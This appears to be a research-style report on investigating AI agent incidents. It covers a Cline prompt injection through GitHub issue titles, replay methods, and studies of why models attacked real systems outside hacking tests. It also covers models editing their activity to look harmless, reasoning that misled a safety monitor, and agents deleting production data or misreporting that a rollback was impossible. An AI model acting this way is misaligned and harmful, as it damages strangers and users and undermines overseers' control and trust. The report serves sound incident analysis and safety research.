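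*AttriGuard* (2026) comes closer to what an investigator needs by testing whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if outside text could supply facts but not instructions. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, though, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Investigators should therefore use the request and the company's policies to establish what the user authorised, separately from any measure of influence.

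### An injection that needed help

The maintainers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort its GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the agent could run commands and edit files, and that any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. The scaffold put the issue's title into the prompt, so a user could pass instructions to the agent in the title. Security researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026, and the maintainers merged a fix about half an hour later.

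On 17 February, someone with unauthorised access to a publishing token released a version of Cline that silently installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

Besides the planted text, this required an agent that had broad permissions and treated a title as an order. According to Willison, the sorting agent did not have access to the publishing credentials, so an attacker would also have needed a weakness in the storage that the project's automated jobs shared. Fixing any one of these problems would probably have blocked the attack.

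The evidence that this route could work is stronger than the evidence that the attacker used it. Khan confirmed the injection on a copy of Cline's project and denied testing it openly on the original, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* rebuilds the timeline partly from a public archive of GitHub activity and lists a series of test issues that the attacker opened and closed on 31 January. LWN's item treats the injection as the way the attacker got the token. To confirm that, investigators would need transcripts of the agent's runs on those issues, or replays of those runs with both the original issue titles and harmless ones.

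The unauthorised release also came eight days after the fix. If the attacker already had the token by 9 February, fixing the agent would not have revoked it.

### A tool error that the agent made worse

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records that the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. Because the folder didn't exist, each file the agent moved overwrote the previous one, and all but one were lost.

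Slashdot reported that the agent then apologised for having failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically". Gupta's own analysis, included in an AI Incident Database report, was more useful. It found that the agent never checked that the folder existed before moving anything into it.

It is still uncertain whether the tool gave the agent a clear error. A replay could help settle this, because Gupta published what the database describes as a record of the full session. Investigators could restore the context just after the failed command, then run the agent 20 times with the original result and 20 times with an unmistakable error message. If the agent stopped only when it got the clear message, the main fault would be in the tool's output, and if it carried on in both versions, the main fault would be in how the agent handles errors. In either case, a scaffold that checked for the folder before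 moving the files would have saved them.

### Where replays can mislead

Investigators who replay an incident could wrongly rule out an injection if a web page changed before anyone saved its text, or if only a newer version of the model is available.

Restoring the software around the model can also introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored each one several times, using a fixed script in place of a model. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they sometimes differed from the original run when tools failed at random. This happened for 9 of the 24 states at a 5% failure rate and for 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

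The final results had matched all along, so anyone who compared only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Investigators should compare each step of a restored run with the original run, not just with other restored runs. With a hosted model, an exact match may be impossible even at the lowest randomness setting, so they have to compare rates of harm over many runs.

An agent may also recognise a replay as a test and behave better than it did in the accident. Suppose it does so in half of the replays and never sends the file in those. A result of 14 against 1 might then become 7 against 1, and the probability from Fisher's test would rise from 0.00002 to about 0.02. The comparison would still favour injection but understate the effect. Realistic stand-in tools reduce this risk. Stopping each replay as soon as the agent chooses its next call also helps, because it gives the agent fewer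 chances to notice anything artificial.

A clear result can still leave the explanation incomplete. Suppose the investigators try a third version, in which the email mentions the outside address but asks for nothing, and the agent still sends the file in 12 of 20 replays. The planted instruction would then explain little, because the agent would send customer data to almost any address it came across. Removing the email would prevent a repeat of that leak, but the agent would still have the same tendency the next time it read a stranger's message.

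## Investigating why a model chose the harmful action

Sometimes investigators rule out planted text and faulty tools, and conclude that the agent did harm because of how it went about its task. This was the case in the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, and in four at Anthropic in which Claude models taking hacking tests got into real systems unrelated to the tests. All three organisations have tried to work out why the models acted this way, using methods that range from reading transcripts to training a model differently and comparing the results.

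### Five explanations for one attack

An agent in a hacking test might attack an unrelated company for several reasons. It may have learned in training to reach the answer by any route that earns a reward, which would be a misgeneralised goal. It may have mistaken the company for part of a simulation. Its instructions may not have specified what was off limits. The task may have had no permitted solution, so the agent kept widening its search, or other agents may have shown it how to carry out the attack.

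Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a transcript alone rarely separates them. If an agent writes "this must be part of the exercise", that could be a sincere conclusion or an excuse. Investigators can test the explanations by changing something and replaying the run, since each implies a different result. If the agent attacked because it thought the company was simulated, good evidence that the company is real should stop it. If the instructions were at fault, a clear limit should stop it, and if the task was impossible, permission to give up should help. Deleting other agents' messages tests their influence. To test for a learned drive, investigators have to compare models with different training, which usually only the developer can do.

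Investigators also have to be careful with the word "believe". They can observe what a model writes while it works, what it answers when someone interrupts to ask, and how its actions change with the evidence it sees. These three mostly agree in a person but disagreed in several of these incidents, so a claim about what the model believed depends on which one the investigator used.

### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts at OpenAI

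ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, has 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

That association is strong, but agents stop working once they solve their task, so agents with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board as well as more reason to ask for help. OpenAI also found that agents joined the board more often when it let them reason for longer, and it had set some of the limits on reasoning far above those in its products. Investigators could separate the effect of time from the effect of being stuck by comparing agents with solved and unsolved tasks after the same number of steps.

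AISI's findings suggest that an impossible task only partly explains why agents go out of bounds. In a number of its runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. But AISI reports that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

OpenAI's agents kept going when a task was impossible instead of accepting failure, and OpenAI attributes this partly to training, where it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the code and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time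 and was also rewarded.

OpenAI searched the model's old reasoning and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI had tuned the search with hindsight, but that alone would not produce a rising trend if the same search covered the whole period. A more serious problem is that models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model finds more openings even if its inclinations stay the same.

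An experiment by Anthropic deals with that difficulty better because it varied the training. Researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws that were easy to exploit so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of eight production Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This is the best published evidence that rewarding shortcuts can lead to break-ins, although Anthropic deliberately encouraged the habit, while OpenAI had been trying to remove it.

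The agents' habit of leaving each other notes also had precedents in training. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through a collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents improvised their own channels when the tool was off. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly level in the training run that OpenAI examined, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Influence from other agents probably explains the scale of the Hugging Face attack better than its motive, because the agents in all four Anthropic incidents worked alone. The simulation also included a board with notes on how to carry out the attack, and the production models did not act on them.

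The rate fell to under 1% of the baseline with OpenAI's production scaffold and system prompt, which is evidence against a drive that operates in every setting. This result helps less in choosing between the other explanations, because OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together. The improvement could have come from clearer limits, different tools or both. OpenAI also describes the scaffold as Codex's in one passage and ChatGPT's in another. Testing the old scaffold with the new prompt, and the new scaffold with the old prompt, would show which change mattered.

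### What Anthropic's models had in front of them

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The same outside partner built all the exercises. Every prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

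| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the setting | What stopped or reduced the attack in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software; 15 outside machines installed it | The internet it had reached was simulated | A flat statement that the host was real; a reminder of the scope just before the next step |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then broke into a stranger's system nearby | It was in a replica of the whole internet, until it recognised a real company | Permission to end the task; a statement in its own reasoning that the setting was real |
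| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | The company was real but part of the exercise | A notice that it had no permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by mistake, then broke into a third party's machine | The machines belonged to the exercise | Anthropic did not replay this one |

When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two recurring behaviours. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in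 whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

Anthropic's researchers reached this view by reading the reasoning, interrupting the recorded runs with questions, replaying them with altered evidence, and using tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. Most of the work was on Mythos 5.

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the results as real in only 1% of its steps. It described them as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and did not address whether they were real in the rest.

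That comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. Suppose the statement justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each new sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs would still raise the probability that the internet was real to 71% (odds of 243 to 99). Mythos 5 saw far more than five in over 1,800 steps. The signs were not fully independent, since a very good simulation would fake many at once, but the model never systematically tested whether it was in one.

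Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as it gathered evidence that the internet was real. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged such effects in up to 88% of its answers, but the figure was near zero by the time it published the package. The figure rose again to about 40% after the scaffold next replaced the context with a summary. If the model had simply been weighing the evidence, a summary of the same events should not have made so much difference.

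Anthropic's most informative replays started when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. At that point, doubt about the simulation was not enough to change what the model did, since it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs either way. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

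The internal research model fits the simulation explanation better. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and stopped attacking once it recognised a real company. Even so, when Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten steps, it would have stopped within 100 steps about 43% of the time. If it was instead committed to continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

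Tools for reading a model's internal activity have added little so far. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 steps, and in 44 of those, one tool translated an internal signal as meaning that the setting was real. The tool can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

### AISI's replays

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its July test, unlike Anthropic in its own. Mythos 5 still described the software maintainers it was deceiving as "personas", so a false prompt about internet access cannot fully explain why the model treats strangers as part of an exercise. AISI wrote in August that the evidence about what the agent believed was mixed. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent that thought the maintainers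 were actors in a game might have done the same, so the edit is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to settle the question with replays at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They had the scaffold's usual process summarise the run up to just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary to say or suggest, in up to 16 ways, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Some copies of the model continued the task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the tool results. Others answered questions about the maintainer and the scope.

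After about four edits telling Mythos 5 that its target was real, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly stress the three failures, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. But the other 22 runs are evidence about the cause, because a direct prohibition prevented most attacks when 16 statements of fact had not. This suggests that Mythos 5 responded more to whether someone had forbidden the attack than to whether it would hurt anyone.

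This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the PyPI upload. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while AISI edited a summary that was soon followed by the agent's own later steps. Anthropic found that position also mattered for reminders of the task's scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

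In the AISI replays, six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The other six may not have known they were doing harm when they attacked, because being asked about harm makes a model consider it. Only 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about real-world harm. In many runs, the model could have worked out that the attack would harm people but never raised the question, which is closer to recklessness than to intent. The result also depended on the question's wording, since just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

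Järviniemi and colleagues also describe "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested, including less capable ones.

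The one-sidedness of the model's reasoning is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so the only possible mistake was to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. A better test would reverse the incentive by using a task in which only a real target counts toward success. If the same model then found bad reasons to call its targets real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

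To test whether the July run was a fluke, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each had a defined target and started with a record of failed attempts. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
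| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters for interpreting the zeros. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, mostly because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, so it might behave worse in an easier setting or if it were more skilled.

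Anthropic published an assessment of the AISI incident on 23 October, the day AISI released its study. Of the 43 runs, Anthropic examined the main one in depth and the eight others in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises the verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty, which is quite different from the "operational failures" of July. The two organisations shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

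### When a clearer instruction stops the attack

Claude Opus 4.7 provides the clearest example of alarming behaviour that stopped once someone clarified the rules. When questioned during the run, it answered 89% of the time that its target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It had inferred that permission from the company's name and from being able to reach the company's website.

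Anthropic replayed the run with different additions. Without any, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, at 67%. A banner on the company's system stating that it did not permit access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read things without changing anything. The rate was zero with a firm note from the operator prohibiting access.

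For this model, the gap in the instructions was a large part of the cause and is easy to fix. But the model was also at fault, because a person hired to test one company's security would be expected to check before attacking another. In only 1.5% of replays did the model's output question who owned the system or who had authorised the attack. When the researchers asked exactly who had granted permission, its answer was always that nobody had, although such a pointed question invites that reply.

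The result also does not hold for every model, as shown by the three AISI runs in which agents ignored "DO NOT ATTACK". Operators can also prohibit only the behavior they anticipate. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Permission to stop is a more general remedy because the operator doesn't have to foresee the harm. Anthropic's internal research model had no way to report that its target was gone. When researchers changed its instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it stopped within four turns of losing the target in every replay. When they started the replay later, after the model had begun writing about whether its surroundings were real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its broken exercise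 eight times, but the command didn't work. Pressure from an impossible task is therefore a good explanation for its later break-in, which a working abort command might have prevented.

### Looking for the cause in training

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not find the suspect behaviour increasing during training. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined from several models, and the rate stayed level or fell. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes involved tasks on mock websites where a flaw had removed the intended solution, and the model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that models trained mainly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

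Anthropic also found a decision it now regards as a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these exercises out because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

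Researchers later took a saved copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a larger set of such exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This experiment shows that Anthropic could have reduced the problem, which reading transcripts alone could not have shown. It doesn't show where the problem came from, and Anthropic says it found no definite root cause. The penalty on questions may deserve its own test, since a model that has learned to ask less might also be less likely to check whether a target is in scope.

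### Replays on newer models, and models that suspect a test

Companies want to know whether their current model would do the same thing. Anthropic replayed its transcripts on nine models, and the results depended on the transcript. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time when the replay began where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it nearly always went ahead when the replay began where the internal research model had turned to its target's neighbours. Anthropic cautions that a model in a replay may react differently to a history written by another model than to its own.

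Fresh simulations avoid the problem, but their results depend heavily on how they are designed. In Anthropic's version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. AISI's figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including creating a fake identity, and used an automated examiner that tried to provoke them. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst of the models they tested, and that ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

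A model can also recognise the simulation, which can bias the results in either direction. An agent that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of AISI's simulated challenges that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do to real people. AISI left the model out of the earlier replays for that reason. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the setting was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such acts as important evidence, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about real people in July.

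An agent may also behave better because it suspects its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of AISI's challenges, so suspicion can hardly have lowered its attack rate. The newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

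### Developers investigating their own models

Only the developer has the training records, and it also has the most to lose from what they contain. OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events, yet the same report describes training that rewarded probing, which increased over time. The combination may have been rare, but the tendency to probe did not arise by chance in one week in July. Anthropic also benefits from its conclusion that its newer models have improved, though it published several unflattering details, including the withdrawn explanation and the training mistake.

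AISI has a different interest. It doesn't sell the models, but its choices about internet access and instructions helped cause the incident, and a study that concentrates on the model draws attention away from those choices. AISI has been open about them, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. AISI lacks the training data to confirm its suspicion that rewards for finishing tasks produced the biased reasoning.

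All three organisations used AI models to sort through the reasoning, but persuasive reasoning can mislead a model that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. Repeated claims in the reasoning that this was a simulation had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. Human readers may be misled in the same way, so it makes sense for investigators to assess the actions before reading the model's explanation.

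Outside review is the obvious remedy. Anthropic agreed in September to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR could contribute most by repeating a few of the decisive replays with its own wording and graders, because both developers and testers found that a small change in a question could change the answer.

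## What reviews of everyday deployment accidents have found

After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could read more than a thousand transcripts. But when an agent deletes a small company's data, the public usually relies on accounts from the data's owner, the vendor of the tools, or a journalist quoting one of them. Owners and vendors each have a reason to blame someone else, so their accounts are most useful when readers can compare them.

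### Replit, July 2025

An AI agent on Replit, a platform where users build software through plain-language requests, deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had spent nine days building an app on the platform. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries returned nothing, the agent responded by running destructive commands.

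The agent could reach the live data because Replit at the time used a single database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for never imagining this was possible.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known the options. The second explanation is plausible, since SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Responders should find out from the provider whether data can be recovered and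 change nothing in the meantime, because someone who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding and overwrite a recoverable copy.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within 72 hours he had announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation seems to have lasted, since by July 2026 Replit's *Data recovery* page offered a different recovery method for each database, with seven days of history for production data on its Core plan. SaaStr notes that the planning mode still does not enforce a code freeze. To enforce one, a user would have to remove the agent's write permission.

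### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. In its apology, which is weak evidence of its reasons, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

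Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping car rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Because the backup was old, recent customers were missing from the database, but the payment company continued to bill them.

Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy the recovery used. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS had its data back. The accident therefore caused a serious outage and days of manual work, but not the permanent data loss that Crane feared when writing 30 hours after the deletion.

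Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway could limit a token to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation. PocketOS wanted the token for managing its services' domains. If those services were in production, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete the production volume.

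Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API (the interface that other programs use) carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to backups. This is probably the best fix in any of these cases, because it works regardless of the agent, token or prompt involved. However, somebody has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a company that didn't check its systems until Monday would have noticed too late.

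Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which has a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it cannot go rogue. That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools can still include a harmful one. The newer connection also does not help if an agent can find an old key on the same computer and call the API directly, as this one did.

### Two accounts from Reddit

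*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal web project and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma needs a scratch database it can wipe to make this comparison, and the agent gave it the live database.

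Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, then rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of files that lacked two of the tables. The agent stopped to check the damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. This admission was far more useful than the Replit agent's false statement about recovery. Backups and other sources restored part of the data.

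A confirmation step might not have prevented this accident. The command was nominally a comparison, so a person approving it would have had to notice that one setting pointed at the live database. A read-only credential for that database would have stopped the reset even if nobody noticed the setting.

The other Reddit account is much less well supported. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, but the post is no longer online, so the only evidence for these figures is the developer's word. If the agent deleted files at a steady rate, about 468 a second, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of them. At PocketOS, by contrast, a single request did all the damage.

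### Amazon's Kiro and a Swedish television season

The cause of an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025 is still in dispute. The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people because AWS never published its internal review. Employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers involved also did not need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

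Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". According to The Decoder, it also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

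That remark is an admission that an AI tool took part. Amazon's published statement does not address whether Kiro chose the deletion or whether an engineer approved it. This matters because Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If an engineer read the plan and agreed to it, "user error" is a fair description, but if Kiro acted alone because its operator had unusually broad permissions, the phrase leaves out Kiro's role in causing the deletion. The internal review could presumably settle which happened.

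The newspaper also reported a second incident. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) repeated a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error with no AI involved. A backup had failed, but the raw footage survives, and the launch has moved to 2027.

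### How well the usual explanations fit

| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Personal project, July 2026 | Project files, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an app | Resolve a problem | Routine work in staging | Rework web pages and repair the database | Work on a live project |
| What the agent did | Deleted the live database | Deleted and re-created an environment (disputed) | Deleted a live storage volume | Had a tool reset 22 live tables | Deleted 48,218 files |
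| What it could reach | One database for testing and production | Whatever its operator could | Everything in the account, with a token it found | The live database | The live files |
| What came back | The data | The service, after 13 hours | All the data, according to Railway | Part of the data | Not established |
| Who reviewed it | Lemkin and Replit | Amazon, internally | Crane and Railway | The developer | The developer, in a deleted post |
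| What changed | Separate databases, better rollback | Mandatory peer review | A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Not established | Not established |

The most consistent finding is that the agents had broad credentials. In all four accidents with enough detail to judge, the agent could destroy something live without a second person's approval. This is partly true by definition, because an agent that cannot delete anything cannot appear in a list of deletions. To learn how much broad credentials add to the risk, researchers would also have to count the agents that have them and cause no damage.

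Confusion between production and testing covers several different faults. Replit had not separated the two, so the agent had no boundary to follow. PocketOS had separated them, but the agent guessed wrongly about which one its action would affect. In the July 2026 accident, the agent gave a live database to a tool meant for disposable ones. The AWS outage does not fit this explanation if the newspaper was right that the agent was repairing a live system.

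The evidence that agents destroy backups is weaker than the first reports from PocketOS suggested. Railway recovered the data, Replit's rollback worked, and the developer in July 2026 had at least some usable copies. More often, owners didn't know which copies existed. Lemkin had only the agent's account at first, and Crane waited more than 30 hours without an answer from Railway. TV4's case shows that a backup can fail without an agent's involvement.

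Replit is the clearest case of written instructions being used in place of enforced limits, since eleven warnings failed to stop the agent. PocketOS also had written safety rules, but the rule its agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The request to Railway was not a git command, so a strict reading of the rule would have allowed the deletion. Better wording might have helped a little, but Crane's conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" still holds. Enforced limits can have gaps too. Railway delayed deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API.

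### What the incident counts include

The AI Incident Database builds its entries from published reports. Its Replit entry, on the *SaaStr* page, draws on five reports, and its PocketOS entry, on the *Railway API* page, draws on three. The database sensibly qualifies both with "reportedly". Its main bias is towards accidents that somebody publicises, for example by posting an agent's apology, which may attract reporters from several countries. If a company quietly restores a backup, there is no report to catalogue.

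Early errors can also persist. The OECD monitor's machine-written entry on PocketOS records "significant data loss", which Railway's recovery contradicts.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by Cyera, a company that sells data security software, is the largest count. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, using sources that included the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, all relevant to companies, in which AI systems caused damage. In 188 of them, an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

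Halamish and Tokarev's largest category is real-world damage, with 137 incidents: 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, 23 silent corruptions of data or code, and 19 financial losses. The others are poor access control (59) and exposure of data or secrets (22). The three categories total 218, which is 30 more than the count of 188 incidents. Some incidents may belong to two categories, or the categories may draw on the wider set of 344, but they do not explain the difference.

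They call all 344 cases verified without defining "verified." Several of their examples are complaints that single users filed on GitHub, including one about an agent that moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between the user's own accounts. Another example, a leak of customer records from the retailer Sears, seems to have come from a badly configured database rather than an agent's decision.

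The collection may also count some events more than once. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. These could be a coincidence or one story retold with different details. Their PocketOS summary, from late May, still describes some data as permanently lost. Their AWS summary repeats the press account of two outages and leaves out Amazon's denial.

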